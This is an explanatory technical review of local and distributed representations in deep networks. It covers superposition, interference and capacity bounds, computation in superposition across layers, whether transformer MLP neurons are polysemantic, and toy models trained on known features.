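# Local and distributed representations in deep networks, and how much the networks can represent

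## What it means for a representation to be local or distributed

An artificial neural network is a computer program built from many simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. A deep network has many layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple function to that sum and outputs a single number, its activation. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well, and nobody decides in advance what a given neuron should respond to. To treat a sentence about a dog differently from a sentence about a cat, the network must produce different activations for the two. Researchers use the word "feature" for a property of the input that a network represents. A network might represent a feature with one neuron, a pattern across thousands of neurons, or some more complicated structure.

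The usual terms come from Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*. In a local representation, each thing has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each thing is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps to represent many things. *The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract Cognitive System* gives a practical test, in which a unit is local if one can interpret it by looking at it alone, and distributed if one must also look at the others. If features are local, a researcher can study a network by labelling its neurons one at a time, and a layer can represent no more features than it has neurons. If features are distributed, those labels will mislead, and a layer may represent many more features than it has neurons.

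### Neurons, directions and axes

The activations of a layer form a vector, or a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of weights across the axes. The distance an activation vector extends along a direction is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by the corresponding weight. A single neuron is the direction whose weights are all zero except one. Single-neuron directions deserve special attention in only some parts of the network.

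Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Within a layer, an attention block moves information between tokens, and then an MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron") processes each token separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the standard form of the MLP block:

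$$\text{output} = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

Here $h$ is the residual-stream vector. The matrix $W_1$ turns it into a typically much longer list of numbers, $\sigma$ applies a nonlinear function to each number, and $W_2$ brings the result back to the width of the stream. The terms $b_1$ and $b_2$ are learned constants. The block's neurons are the entries of the list after $\sigma$ is applied. In the original transformer, $\sigma$ was ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

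Because $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately, the function an MLP block computes depends on its neuron axes. For example, rotating the axes before applying ReLU changes which values it sets to zero. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) attributes the alignment of features with single neurons to activation functions of this kind, which treat some directions differently from others.

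The residual stream has no such function acting on its coordinates. Components read from it and write to it through matrices, so rotating the whole stream, and every matrix to match, would give exactly the same model. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) replaced the one slightly axis-dependent operation in a model of about 200 million parameters and then applied such a rotation. The model's loss (a measure of prediction error) hardly changed. By this argument, a single coordinate should mean no more than a random direction does.

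In trained models, some stream axes do stand out, with certain coordinates taking values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage and colleagues tentatively attributed this to Adam, the common training algorithm, because it rescales each weight's update separately. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* supports this explanation with a small language model that showed no special stream axes when trained with plain gradient descent instead of Adam. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, measured how much the axes matter by matching each stream unit in one model with its best-correlated unit in another. The average correlation was 0.27 on the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap is tiny, though it appeared in all 12 pairs of models, and the best possible rotation gave a much higher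 correlation than either. The stream's axes therefore carry a little meaning, but strong evidence for single-neuron codes has to come from the MLP blocks.

### Coloured shapes in three codes

In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe compared several ways neurons could represent coloured shapes, and *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) reworked the comparison for artificial networks. As an example, ten colours and ten shapes make 100 possible objects, and we can assume each neuron is either on or off.

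A local code gives each object its own neuron, so it needs 100 neurons. The code is very flexible to read, though it looks wasteful. It can represent a red circle and a blue square at the same time without confusion, and a neuron in the next layer can respond to any set of objects, such as black circles and white triangles but not black triangles or white circles. However, the code does not generalise. If the network learns something about red circles by changing the weights that leave the red-circle neuron, nothing changes for red squares.

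A compositional code has one neuron per colour and one per shape, 20 in all, and switches on two of them for each object. Anything learned through the "red" neuron applies to every red object, including shapes that never appeared in red during training. Hinton and colleagues made the same point with apes. If a network represents chimpanzees and gorillas with similar patterns, learning that chimpanzees like onions automatically raises its estimate of how likely gorillas are to like them.

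When each color and each shape has its own neuron, a later neuron that applies a threshold to a weighted sum of their outputs cannot pick out every set of objects. Suppose it should respond only to black circles and white triangles. Its input for a black circle plus its input for a white triangle contains one weight each for black, white, circle and triangle. So does its input for a black triangle plus its input for a white circle. The two totals are equal, so the first two objects cannot both exceed a threshold that the other two both miss. Showing two objects at once causes a related difficulty, which psychologists call the binding problem. A red circle with a blue square activates the same four neurons as a red square with a blue circle.

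A dense code numbers the objects and writes each number in binary. Seven neurons are enough, since they have 128 possible patterns and six have only 64. But the "red" objects are then ten patterns with nothing in common, and in general no single weighted sum of the seven neurons will select them. Superimposing the patterns of two objects may produce the pattern of a third. Similar patterns also need not belong to similar objects, so any generalisation depends on how the objects happened to be numbered.

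Olah argues that these codes differ in two separate respects, composition and superposition, rather than on a single scale from least to most distributed. Composition means that independent features combine freely, as colour and shape do. Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. More of one generally means less of the other, because a layer has a limited number of patterns. A layer of $m$ on-off neurons has $2^m$ patterns. If $n$ features can occur in any combination, they need $2^n$ patterns, so $n$ cannot exceed $m$. If only one thing ever occurs at a time, the layer can have a pattern for each of $2^m$ things. Of the two benefits often credited to distributed codes, good generalisation comes from composition, and fitting in more features than neurons comes from superposition.

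Thorpe's fourth code is a mixture of local and distributed. It uses separate neurons for colour and shape, but the colours share neurons with each other, and so do the shapes. Five neurons form ten different pairs, so one could assign a pair to each of ten colours and do the same for ten shapes with five more neurons, representing 20 features in 10 neurons. If green is the pair A and B, a later neuron can detect it by adding A and B and firing only when the total reaches two. Six of the other colours also switch on one of these two neurons, which is an example of interference, but the threshold removes it. The scheme fails when several colours appear together. For example, if one colour switches on A and C and another switches on B and D, the later neuron will fire even if green is absent.

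Codes like this therefore work only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active on any one input. Hinton and colleagues found the same condition in 1986 for coarse coding, in which each unit covers a large zone of possible features and the overlap of the active zones identifies the feature. For a feature with six continuous parameters, doubling the radius of the zones makes the encoding 32 times as accurate, provided that few features are present at once. The next section discusses how many features a layer of a given width can represent this way.

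Whether a code is local also depends on which items one considers. The 20-neuron code is local for colours and distributed for coloured shapes. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto define "distributed" as a many-to-many relation between two descriptions, such as concepts and neurons. They compare the word to "moving", which also means little without a reference point.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

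A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Superposition produces such neurons, as neuron A above shows. They can also arise without it, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example with two features and two neurons.

Let the features have values $f_1$ and $f_2$, and begin with one neuron for each. Now rotate the code by 45 degrees. The neurons output

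$$n_1 = \frac{f_1 - f_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad n_2 = \frac{f_1 + f_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Both neurons now respond to both features, so someone who labelled them one at a time would call both polysemantic. But the two feature directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere. Adding the neurons and dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives back $f_1$ exactly, whatever $f_2$ is, and subtracting $n_1$ from $n_2$ and dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives back $f_2$. There would be superposition only if the same plane held a third feature, which would have to overlap at least one of the others.

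A rotation like this loses no information in the residual stream, but it can when a ReLU follows it. With $f_1 = f_2 = 1$, the neurons output 0 and about 1.41. With $f_1 = 0$ and $f_2 = 2$, they would output about −1.41 and 1.41, but the ReLU turns the negative number into zero, so the two inputs become indistinguishable. This is some reason for features in MLP blocks to line up with neurons, but they need not, so a count of polysemantic neurons is weak evidence about superposition even in an MLP block. Testing for superposition requires finding the feature directions and checking whether they overlap.

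### Reading, computing and storing

Spratling (2005), in *Local versus distributed*, complained that the two words describe neural codes poorly and invite misunderstanding. In a transformer, much of the misunderstanding comes from using "local" for where a feature can be read, where the network computes it, and where the weights store a fact, even though these places can differ.

Suppose a single MLP neuron in layer 10 activates on French text, so the feature is computed as locally as possible. The neuron adds its output to the residual stream through its column of $W_2$, which has weights over all the stream's coordinates, so the feature becomes a direction in the stream. Later blocks add to the stream rather than replace it, so a researcher may still be able to read "French" at layer 20. Reading it there doesn't show which layer computed the feature, or whether one neuron or five hundred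 did.

When no text about Paris is passing through the network, no activation represents the fact that Paris is the capital of France. The network only has weights that would produce the right answer if someone asked. Hinton and colleagues observed that in a distributed memory each connection strength helps store many patterns, so no particular place holds a particular item. They expected separate modules for very different kinds of content, with distributed patterns inside each, and called their representations "local at a global scale but global at a local scale." Transformers divide work at least roughly this way, since MLP blocks often retrieve facts while attention mostly moves information around. But Barez and colleagues point out that finding the component that retrieves a fact does not guarantee reliable control over it.

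### The grandmother cell, and three current answers

Neuroscientists have argued over the same question for decades, usually under the name of the grandmother cell, a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one's grandmother and nothing else. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, traces the name to a joke Jerome Lettvin told in a 1969 lecture at MIT, about a fictional neurosurgeon who removed a patient's cells for "mother" and then moved on to the cells for "grandmother". At about the same time, the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski seriously proposed a similar idea, the gnostic unit. The grandmother cell was appealing because researchers kept finding cells that respond selectively, and more selectively at later stages of visual processing. But the idea was vague, and people disagreed about whether the cell was for one particular grandmother or grandmothers in general,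 and whether it should respond to her voice as well as her face.

Later recordings from people support something between fully local and fully distributed representation. In *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, cells responded on average to only 1 to 3 percent of the pictures shown. One cell in the hippocampus produced 45 percent of its spikes in response to a picture of Stonehenge. Researchers could tell from such cells which person a picture showed, but generally not which picture of that person it was. The recordings are consistent with a small group of cells representing each concept, with one cell per concept as the extreme case. In *The Value of Failure in Science*, Barwich treats the grandmother cell as an instructive failure, but Roy (2020), in a commentary on that paper, disputes that it failed.

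There are now three answers for artificial networks. The oldest is that single neurons carry features. Researchers have found neurons that track punctuation, grammatical number, sentiment or a particular programming language. The idea regained strong support in 2026, including from Arora, Wu and colleagues, who argued for MLP neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.

Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, led researchers to study directions in activation space. Under the linear representation hypothesis, an activation vector is approximately a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. An early sign of this was that subtracting the word vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) extracted a large list of directions from the residual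 stream of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and for 82 percent of them, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. This is strong evidence that those directions don't correspond to single neurons. It is weaker evidence that neurons in general don't represent single features, because the study looked for features in the residual stream, where there is least reason to expect them to align with single units.

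The third answer is that some features need more than one direction. De Varda and colleagues cite work that found the days of the week arranged on a circle and numbers on a helix. A single direction can put Monday to Sunday in order, but it leaves Sunday and Monday at opposite ends, whereas a circle makes them neighbours. The three answers are more compatible than the debate suggests, because a neuron is one kind of direction, a circle lies in a plane spanned by two directions, and a neuron can respond to one stretch of a curve. The disagreement is over which answer describes most of what a trained network does.

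### A ladder of evidence

The claim that a network "represents" something often differs considerably in strength from one study to another. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of strength, which can be condensed into four.

At the lowest level, someone can read the feature from the activations, usually with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum fitted to predict a named property. Thorpe's codes show that a successful probe can establish little. A probe for "red" works perfectly on the 100-neuron local code because it can add up the ten neurons for red objects, even though the code has no separate representation of red. A probe can also fail when the information is present, as it usually would on the seven-neuron code.

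A stronger claim is that the researcher has identified the direction in which the network represents the feature. This is harder to establish than that a probe can read the feature, because several directions may predict the same property equally well. If all the red objects in the test data are round, a probe that detects roundness will appear to detect redness.

The next level of evidence is intervention, in which the researcher switches the feature off or turns it up and checks whether the network's behaviour changes as the claim predicts. At the highest level, the feature is part of an explanation of the computation that can predict how the network will respond to changes that weren't used to build the explanation.

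A result on one rung does not establish the claims on the rungs below it. For example, researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that makes language models more or less likely to refuse a request, which is a success on the third rung. But Barez and colleagues warn that this does not show the direction is the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one, since there may be other structures affecting refusal that have not been found.

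## How many features and functions fit into a layer of fixed width

Thorpe's colour code represented ten colours with five neurons, and it worked as long as only one colour appeared at a time. The layers of a language model have thousands of dimensions and may represent millions of features, many of them active at once. How well this kind of code works at that size depends mostly on how many features are active together and on whether the next layer only reads them or computes something new from them.

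### Signal and interference

Suppose a layer has $m$ dimensions and represents $d$ features. Feature $i$ has a value $f_i$ and a direction $w_i$. Under the linear representation hypothesis, the layer's activation vector $h$ is then

$$h = Wf = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f_i w_i$$

The columns of the matrix $W$ are the feature directions. Trained networks may follow this equation only roughly.

To recover feature $i$, a later neuron takes a weighted sum of the activations, with weights $v_i$. The result has two parts, which Shi and colleagues call signal and cross-talk:

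$$v_i^\top h = \underbrace{(v_i^\top w_i)\, f_i}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \neq i} (v_i^\top w_j)\, f_j}_{\text{interference}}$$

If there are no more features than dimensions, all the directions can be at right angles to each other. Setting $v_i = w_i$ then makes every interference term zero. With more features than dimensions, no choice of weights removes all the interference.

The readout weights $v_i$ don't have to match the direction $w_i$. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives the example of a "cat" feature and a "happy" feature whose directions overlap. If each feature's readout is perpendicular to the other feature's direction, both readouts are exact. The paper also constructs large codes in which all the feature directions are nearly parallel, by adding the same long vector to each, and linear readouts still recover the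 features with little error. So features with similar directions don't necessarily interfere. But if every direction and every readout has a length near 1, unrelated features must have nearly perpendicular directions.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest example of superposition puts two features in a single dimension. Let the features $f_1$ and $f_2$ each be 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, independently of each other, and let the activation be $h = f_1 - f_2$. A ReLU readout estimates $f_1$ as $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and $f_2$ as $\text{ReLU}(-h)$. These estimates are exactly right when at most one feature is on. When both are on, which happens with probability $p^2$, they cancel and both estimates are 0.

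A common measure of such a readout is $R^2$, the share of a feature's variance that the readout explains. It is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a readout that does no better than always guessing the average. Each feature has variance $p(1-p)$, so here

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

For features that are on 1 percent of the time, this is about 0.99, and it approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

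The best linear readout reaches a squared correlation of only 0.5 with $f_1$, whatever $p$ is, because the covariance of $f_1$ with $h$ is $p(1-p)$ and the variance of $h$ is $2p(1-p)$. A linear readout that is right when $h$ is 0 or 1 must output −1 when only the second feature is on, whereas the ReLU outputs 0. Making the features rarer doesn't help the linear readout, because its errors become rare at the same rate as the feature.

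Giving the whole dimension to $f_1$ and always guessing 0 for $f_2$ would have an expected squared error of 0.01 at $p = 0.01$, compared with $2p^2 = 0.0002$ for the shared code with the ReLU. Sharing has the lower error whenever $p$ is below one half. A linear regression on this activation would explain only half of each feature's variance, even though the next layer could recover both features almost perfectly.

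Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, behave similarly. Each pair has an overlap of −1/2, so when only one feature is active, the ReLU removes the negative interference on the other two and recovery is exact. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses red, green and blue as the features to illustrate what goes wrong when all three are active. Dark red (one-third red, no green or blue) gives the same point in the plane as salmon (full red, two-thirds green, two-thirds blue), so no readout could tell them apart. If at most two of the three colours can be present, each point again has only one interpretation.

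### How much the directions must overlap

For a layer with many features, one can calculate how small the overlaps could possibly be. Let every direction have length 1, and put all the overlaps in the $d \times d$ matrix $G = W^\top W$. Its diagonal entries are 1, so its eigenvalues add up to $d$. But the directions span at most $m$ dimensions, so at most $m$ of the eigenvalues are non-zero. The sum of their squares is smallest when the total is spread evenly, with $m$ eigenvalues of $d/m$ each, and then it is $d^2/m$. The sum of squared eigenvalues also equals the sum of all the squared entries of $G$, of which the diagonal contributes $d$. The remaining entries are the overlaps between different features, which gives

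$$\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i^\top w_j)^2 \;\geq\; \frac{d^2}{m} - d = \frac{d(d-m)}{m}$$

There are $d(d-1)$ such entries, so the average squared overlap is at least $(d-m)/(m(d-1))$. The largest overlap in the layer is therefore at least the square root of this value, which is called the Welch bound.

For 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, a common width for a residual stream, the bound gives a typical overlap of 0.0153, or an angle of about 89 degrees. Directions chosen at random would have a typical overlap of $1/\sqrt{m}$, or 0.0156, so even a perfect arrangement has only slightly less overlap than a random one.

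Suppose 50 of the features are active, each with strength 1. The interference on any one readout is a sum of about 50 overlaps, some positive and some negative. If their signs are independent, the sum has a typical size of $\sqrt{50} \times 0.0153$, or about 0.11, compared with a signal of 1. A later neuron with a threshold of 0.5 would be wrong only when the interference was more than 4.6 times its typical size. If the interference is roughly normally distributed, that happens about twice in a million readings, or about once every five inputs when all 100,000 features are read.

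A linear readout without a threshold does very poorly on the same activations. Shi and colleagues show that for $d$ independent features of equal variance in $m$ dimensions, any linear readout leaves at least $d - m$ features' worth of variance unexplained, so the average $R^2$ is at most $m/d$. This limit is one half for two features in one dimension, as found above, and 0.04 for 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions. A feature that is active on one input in 2,000 has a variance of about 0.0005, while the interference has a variance of about 0.012, over 20 times as much. With the threshold, $R^2$ would be above 0.99. Probes that classify inputs include a threshold and would do well here, but judged by a linear regression, the layer would appear to contain almost no information about the features.

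### More features or more active features

The same calculation shows how the cost changes with the number of features and with the number active at once.

| Features | Active at once | Width | Typical interference | False detections per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50 | 4,096 | 0.11 | 0.2 |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 4,096 | 0.11 | 30 |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 6,000 | 0.09 | 0.2 |
| 100,000 | 200 | 4,096 | 0.22 | 1,000 |
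| 100,000 | 200 | 14,600 | 0.11 | 0.2 |

Multiplying the number of features by a hundred hardly changes the typical interference. More false detections occur because a hundred times as many readouts could go wrong, but a layer about 50 percent wider would bring false detections back down. With four times as many active features, the layer needs to be about 3.6 times as wide.

These figures assume that features are active independently of one another. Interference will be worse if features that often occur together have overlapping directions. A network can do better than the table by giving overlapping directions to features that rarely occur together.

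### Widths that guarantee recovery

The table describes typical inputs. On an unlucky input, all the overlaps might have the same sign, and 50 overlaps of 0.0153 would add up to 0.77, well above the threshold. Keeping every overlap below $\varepsilon/k$ guarantees an error below $\varepsilon$ for every combination of $k$ active features with values between −1 and 1. Random directions achieve this with a width of about $4k^2 \ln d / \varepsilon^2$.

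Garg and colleagues proved that a linear readout can't do much better than this. At a fixed error, a width of order $k^2 \log d$ is enough, and a width of order $(k^2/\log k)\log(d/k)$ is necessary, even when the readouts can differ from the feature directions. Their proof starts from the fact that in a narrow layer, any large enough group of features must contain a pair that interferes. A theorem about graphs then implies that some feature suffers interference from at least $2k$ others. At least $k$ of those interfere with the same sign, and activating these $k$ together produces an error above the limit.

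They also showed that adding a bias and a ReLU to each readout doesn't significantly reduce the required width when features are either on or off. The ReLU helped a great deal in the example of two features in one dimension, but that readout fails when both features are on. This failure matters little on average, but it rules out a guarantee.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues found the same gap between typical and worst cases. They studied features that are either on or off and checked whether the readout $\text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$ identifies exactly which ones are on. The readout succeeds with high probability on a random set of up to order $m/\log d$ active features. Success on every set is guaranteed only up to order $\sqrt{m}$ active features, even when the feature directions are spread as evenly as possible.

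A more powerful readout needs much less width. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, studies how to recover a long list of mostly zero values from a small number of weighted sums. One standard method picks, from all the lists of feature values that would produce $h$, the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. With suitable directions, including random ones, this recovers every set of $k$ active features exactly from a width of order $k \log(d/k)$. For 50 active features out of 100,000, that expression is about 380, while $k^2 \log d$ is about 29,000. Both expressions omit constant factors, so they show how the required width grows rather than its actual size.

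A network layer computes one weighted sum per neuron and applies a simple function to each sum, so it can't solve this optimisation problem in a single step. A researcher using an optimiser could therefore recover features that the next layer couldn't read directly.

### Directions, usable features and bits

The number of directions that fit into $m$ dimensions with every overlap below some fixed limit grows exponentially with $m$. But the limit must shrink as more features become active at once, so a layer cannot always use exponentially many features. By the formula for random directions, a layer of 4,096 dimensions with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ has guaranteed room for about 2 trillion features if at most three are active at once. With five active it has room for about 28,000, and with ten active for only 13, far fewer than the 4,096 that would fit if each feature had its own dimension. The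 formula is conservative because it covers every possible combination of active features, but it shows how much the exponential growth depends on sparsity.

Small pairwise overlaps are not always enough either. The three colour directions are as far apart as three directions in a plane can be, but they still cancel when all three are equally active. The next layer can also respond to only as many readouts as it has neurons. Garg and colleagues mention this limit as a reason to think that layers do more than extract stored features one at a time.

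A layer's capacity can also be measured in bits, without geometry, but the result depends on the precision of the activations. A single real number with unlimited precision could encode an entire library in its digits. If each of 4,096 coordinates has 256 distinguishable levels, or 8 bits, the layer can hold at most 32,768 bits. Specifying which 50 of 100,000 features are active takes about 616 bits. The main limit in this example is therefore the difficulty of reading the features with the simple operations available to the next layer, rather than the number of bits the layer can hold.

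### From storing features to computing with them

Besides storing features in a layer, a network has to compute new features from old ones, for example by detecting that "Paris" and "asks about a country" are both active. The simplest way is to give each new feature its own neuron. For inputs that are 0 or 1, a neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ outputs 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, which is their logical AND.

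Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a limit on how many functions a network can compute by sharing neurons. Suppose one network design can compute any list of $N$ pairwise ANDs if its weights are set correctly. The same ANDs can appear in $N!$ different orders, and each order needs different weights, so the weights must contain at least $\log_2 N!$ bits, which is about $N \log_2 N$ for large $N$. A layer with $m$ inputs and $m$ neurons has $m^2$ weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits and the number of layers is fixed, then $N$ can be at most of order $m^2/\log m$. For a single layer with $m = 4{,}096$ and one bit per weight, the limit is roughly 850,000 functions, or about 200 per neuron, which is far fewer than the trillions of features the layer could store.

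The argument doesn't depend on the details of the activation function, and a version of it allows errors on some inputs. It relies on the network being able to compute every list in the family, so a network that only has to compute one particular set of functions might need far fewer weights. For instance, a million functions that follow a simple pattern may take few weights to compute.

Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to the limit. With about $\sqrt{N}\log N$ neurons, they compute $N$ ANDs exactly, with both inputs and outputs in superposition, and the results can feed into further layers without errors building up. But the basic construction assumes that at most two input features are active at once. Allowing $k$ active features increases the required network size by a factor of about $k2^k \log d$. At $k = 20$, $k2^k$ is about 21 million, so we can conclude little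 from the construction about layers with dozens of active features.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, showed how shared neurons can make the AND of every pair of inputs available at once. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so it activates when at least two of its inputs are on. The value of "A and B" is approximately the average of all the neurons connected to both A and B. If both inputs are on, all of these neurons activate, and the average is near 1. If only A is on, only the few neurons also connected to another active input activate, so the average is near 0.

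For a fixed number of active features, the required width grows only as $\log^8 d$ if each of the $d$ inputs has its own dimension, and roughly as $\sqrt{d}$ if the inputs are themselves in superposition. But Shi and colleagues point out that $\log_2^8 d$ is about 25 billion for a million inputs. For 100,000 inputs it is about 5.8 billion, which is more than the 5 billion pairs of inputs, so using one neuron per pair might well take fewer neurons at that size.

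This result is compatible with Adler and Shavit's limit, even though there are about $d^2/2$ pairs, which seems far more functions than the limit allows for a layer of width $\sqrt{d}$. Computing all pairs is one fixed task, so the weights don't have to specify which pairs matter. Whatever reads the layer selects the pairs. Hänni and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already makes every pairwise AND readable, so a successful probe for "A and B" is poor evidence that the network learned to compute it during training.

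### Noise over several layers

Small errors matter more when a network uses shared neurons in one layer after another. Hänni and colleagues therefore place an error-correcting layer after each computing layer, which doubles the depth. They sketch a proof that a network of width $m$ can then imitate a circuit of width about $(m/k^2)^{1.5}$ on almost all inputs, where $k$ limits how many of the circuit's features are active at any stage. If we ignore constants and logarithms, a network of width 4,096 can imitate a circuit of width about 33,000 when $k = 2$. When $k = 4$, the circuit width falls to 4,096, which is no better than one feature per neuron.

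Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, explain where the errors come from. They embed many small circuits in one large network, copying each circuit neuron onto several network neurons that other circuits also use. When a circuit is active, some of its signal leaks into inactive circuits that share its neurons. In the next layer, the inactive circuits pass that noise back to the active ones. Although an inactive circuit has activations of zero, its weights still transmit noise, so the error depends on the total number of circuits as well as the number of active ones.

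This feedback first appears in the second layer, so an experiment with a single computing layer will miss it. Without any suppression, the noise would grow by a factor of about $\sqrt{Tc/m}$ per layer, where $T$ is the number of circuits, $c$ is the number of neurons each would need on its own, and $m$ is the width of the large network. The factor exceeds 1 whenever the circuits share neurons. Linsefors and Bushnaq suppress the noise with the flat part of the ReLU: if a neuron belongs only to inactive circuits, small disturbances leave its output at zero. For this to work, each circuit must use only a small fraction of the network's neurons. The number of circuits can then reach about

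$$T \approx \frac{m^2}{z^2 c^2}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $z$ is the number of circuits active at once. Like Adler and Shavit's limit, this grows with the square of the width.

An MLP block with 16,384 neurons has room for 4,096 circuits if each circuit needs four neurons of its own. If circuits share neurons, the formula gives about 168,000 circuits when ten are active at once, but only 6,700 when 50 are. Beyond 64 active circuits, the block would fit fewer circuits with sharing than without it. The logarithmic factors lower this break-even point further.

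### Whether MLP neurons are in superposition

These results are the background to a claim that Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, made in November 2026. In a well-trained transformer that is close to full capacity, Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. A network with plenty of spare room would need no superposition anywhere. The post gives four reasons:

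1. Superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.
2. The residual stream needs compression much more than the MLP neurons do.
3. Correcting the errors is probably not worth the cost.
4. VPD, a method that splits a model's weights into simpler components, found fewer active components in MLP blocks than there are neurons.

The second reason is the most convincing, and simple arithmetic supports it. In a model with 32 layers, each with 16,384 MLP neurons, and a residual stream of width 4,096, the MLP neurons alone write 524,288 outputs into the stream, or 128 for every dimension. Even if each neuron represented exactly one distinct feature, the stream would have to hold these outputs in overlapping directions. The stream mostly stores features and passes them on, and sharing directions does little harm there, because when a neuron reads the stream, its activation function can remove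 the small interference before it reaches the next layer. If features shared neurons as well, this would add a second source of interference at the step that would otherwise remove the first.

The strength of the noise argument depends on how many circuits are active at once. If dozens are, the known constructions gain little or nothing from sharing MLP neurons. If only two or three are, the benefit could be large, and Adler and Shavit's networks show that exact computation over many layers is possible then. A trained network might also use a better method than any designed so far, or tolerate errors that a mathematician would want to exclude.

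Hänni and colleagues' error-correction method doubles the number of layers, which is a serious drawback. But a network with very sparse features would get a much wider circuit in return, so the third reason also depends on sparsity. The fourth reason is direct evidence from a trained model, though its strength depends on how completely the method used there finds the model's components.

Experiments with small trained models have not established how many functions a layer of fixed width can compute. One model seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced its advantage to inputs that were unintentionally mixed into the training targets. The advantage disappeared when the mixing was removed.

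In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that an MLP neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at the same time in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This fits Linsefors's view, but it doesn't rule out superposition, which only works if the features sharing a neuron are rarely active together. A better test would be to check whether the same neuron contributes unrelated concepts on different inputs.

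### More facts than neurons

Language models know more facts than they have neurons, and the post takes up this obvious objection to Linsefors's view. The facts don't each need their own neuron, even if a neuron can't serve several features, because a fact stored in the weights is different from a feature represented in the activations, and many facts can use the same feature.

Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in layer 28 of Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model's output toward the word "John", both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it asks for the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at the inputs would call this neuron polysemantic. But its output has the same meaning both times, so it can contribute to two facts while representing one feature, roughly "the answer is John".

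Subjects with the same answer can share a neuron because their directions in the residual stream are nearly perpendicular. Suppose 50 subjects have "John" as their answer, and each has its own direction in a stream of width 4,096. A neuron for "John" can use the sum of those 50 directions as its input weights. Each of these subjects then gives the neuron an input of about 1, while an unrelated subject gives it interference of about $\sqrt{50}/64$, or 0.11. A threshold of 0.5 easily separates the two. If all 16,384 neurons in a block did the same for other answers, the block would store about 800,000 facts without any neuron representing more than one feature.

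That figure is optimistic, because other features are usually active in the stream too. With ten others active, the interference rises to about 0.37, and a single neuron would make frequent mistakes. The network could reduce the errors by storing each fact in several neurons and combining their outputs. Shone and Dunlap did find that many neurons usually have to be changed before the model gets a fact wrong, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

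The number of weights sets a more general limit. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, treat an MLP block as a Hebbian memory, which stores many associations by adding them together in the same weights. They calculate the weights directly from a list of facts, without training, and the resulting block can recall the facts when placed inside a transformer. It stores $F$ facts using on the order of $F \log F$ parameters. This is the best possible growth rate, since picking one of $F$ answers for each fact takes $\log_2 F$ bits.

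An MLP block with 16,384 neurons and a residual stream of width 4,096 has about 134 million weights. At one bit per weight, they could store roughly 6 million facts, or more than 350 per neuron. So the fact that a model stores more facts than it has neurons is not evidence that its MLP neurons are in superposition.

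## Small networks trained on known features

The constructions in the previous section prove that a layer can hold more features than it has dimensions, but they do not show that training would ever produce such a layer. This is hard to check in a language model because nobody has a complete list of its features. Researchers therefore train small networks on artificial data whose features they have chosen, so that they can read each feature's direction from the weights and see whether it overlaps with the others.

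Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, began this line of work. Their network compresses $d$ features into a layer of $m$ dimensions and then tries to reconstruct them. Each feature is zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

$$h = Wf, \qquad \hat{f} = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

As before, column $w_i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$. The decoder reuses the encoder's matrix, so there is no doubt about which direction belongs to which feature. The biases $b$ are learned. Training minimises the average of

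$$L = \sum_i I_i\,(f_i - \hat{f}_i)^2$$

where $I_i$ is an importance that the experimenter assigns to each feature. It stands in for how much a real network's predictions would improve if it represented that feature.

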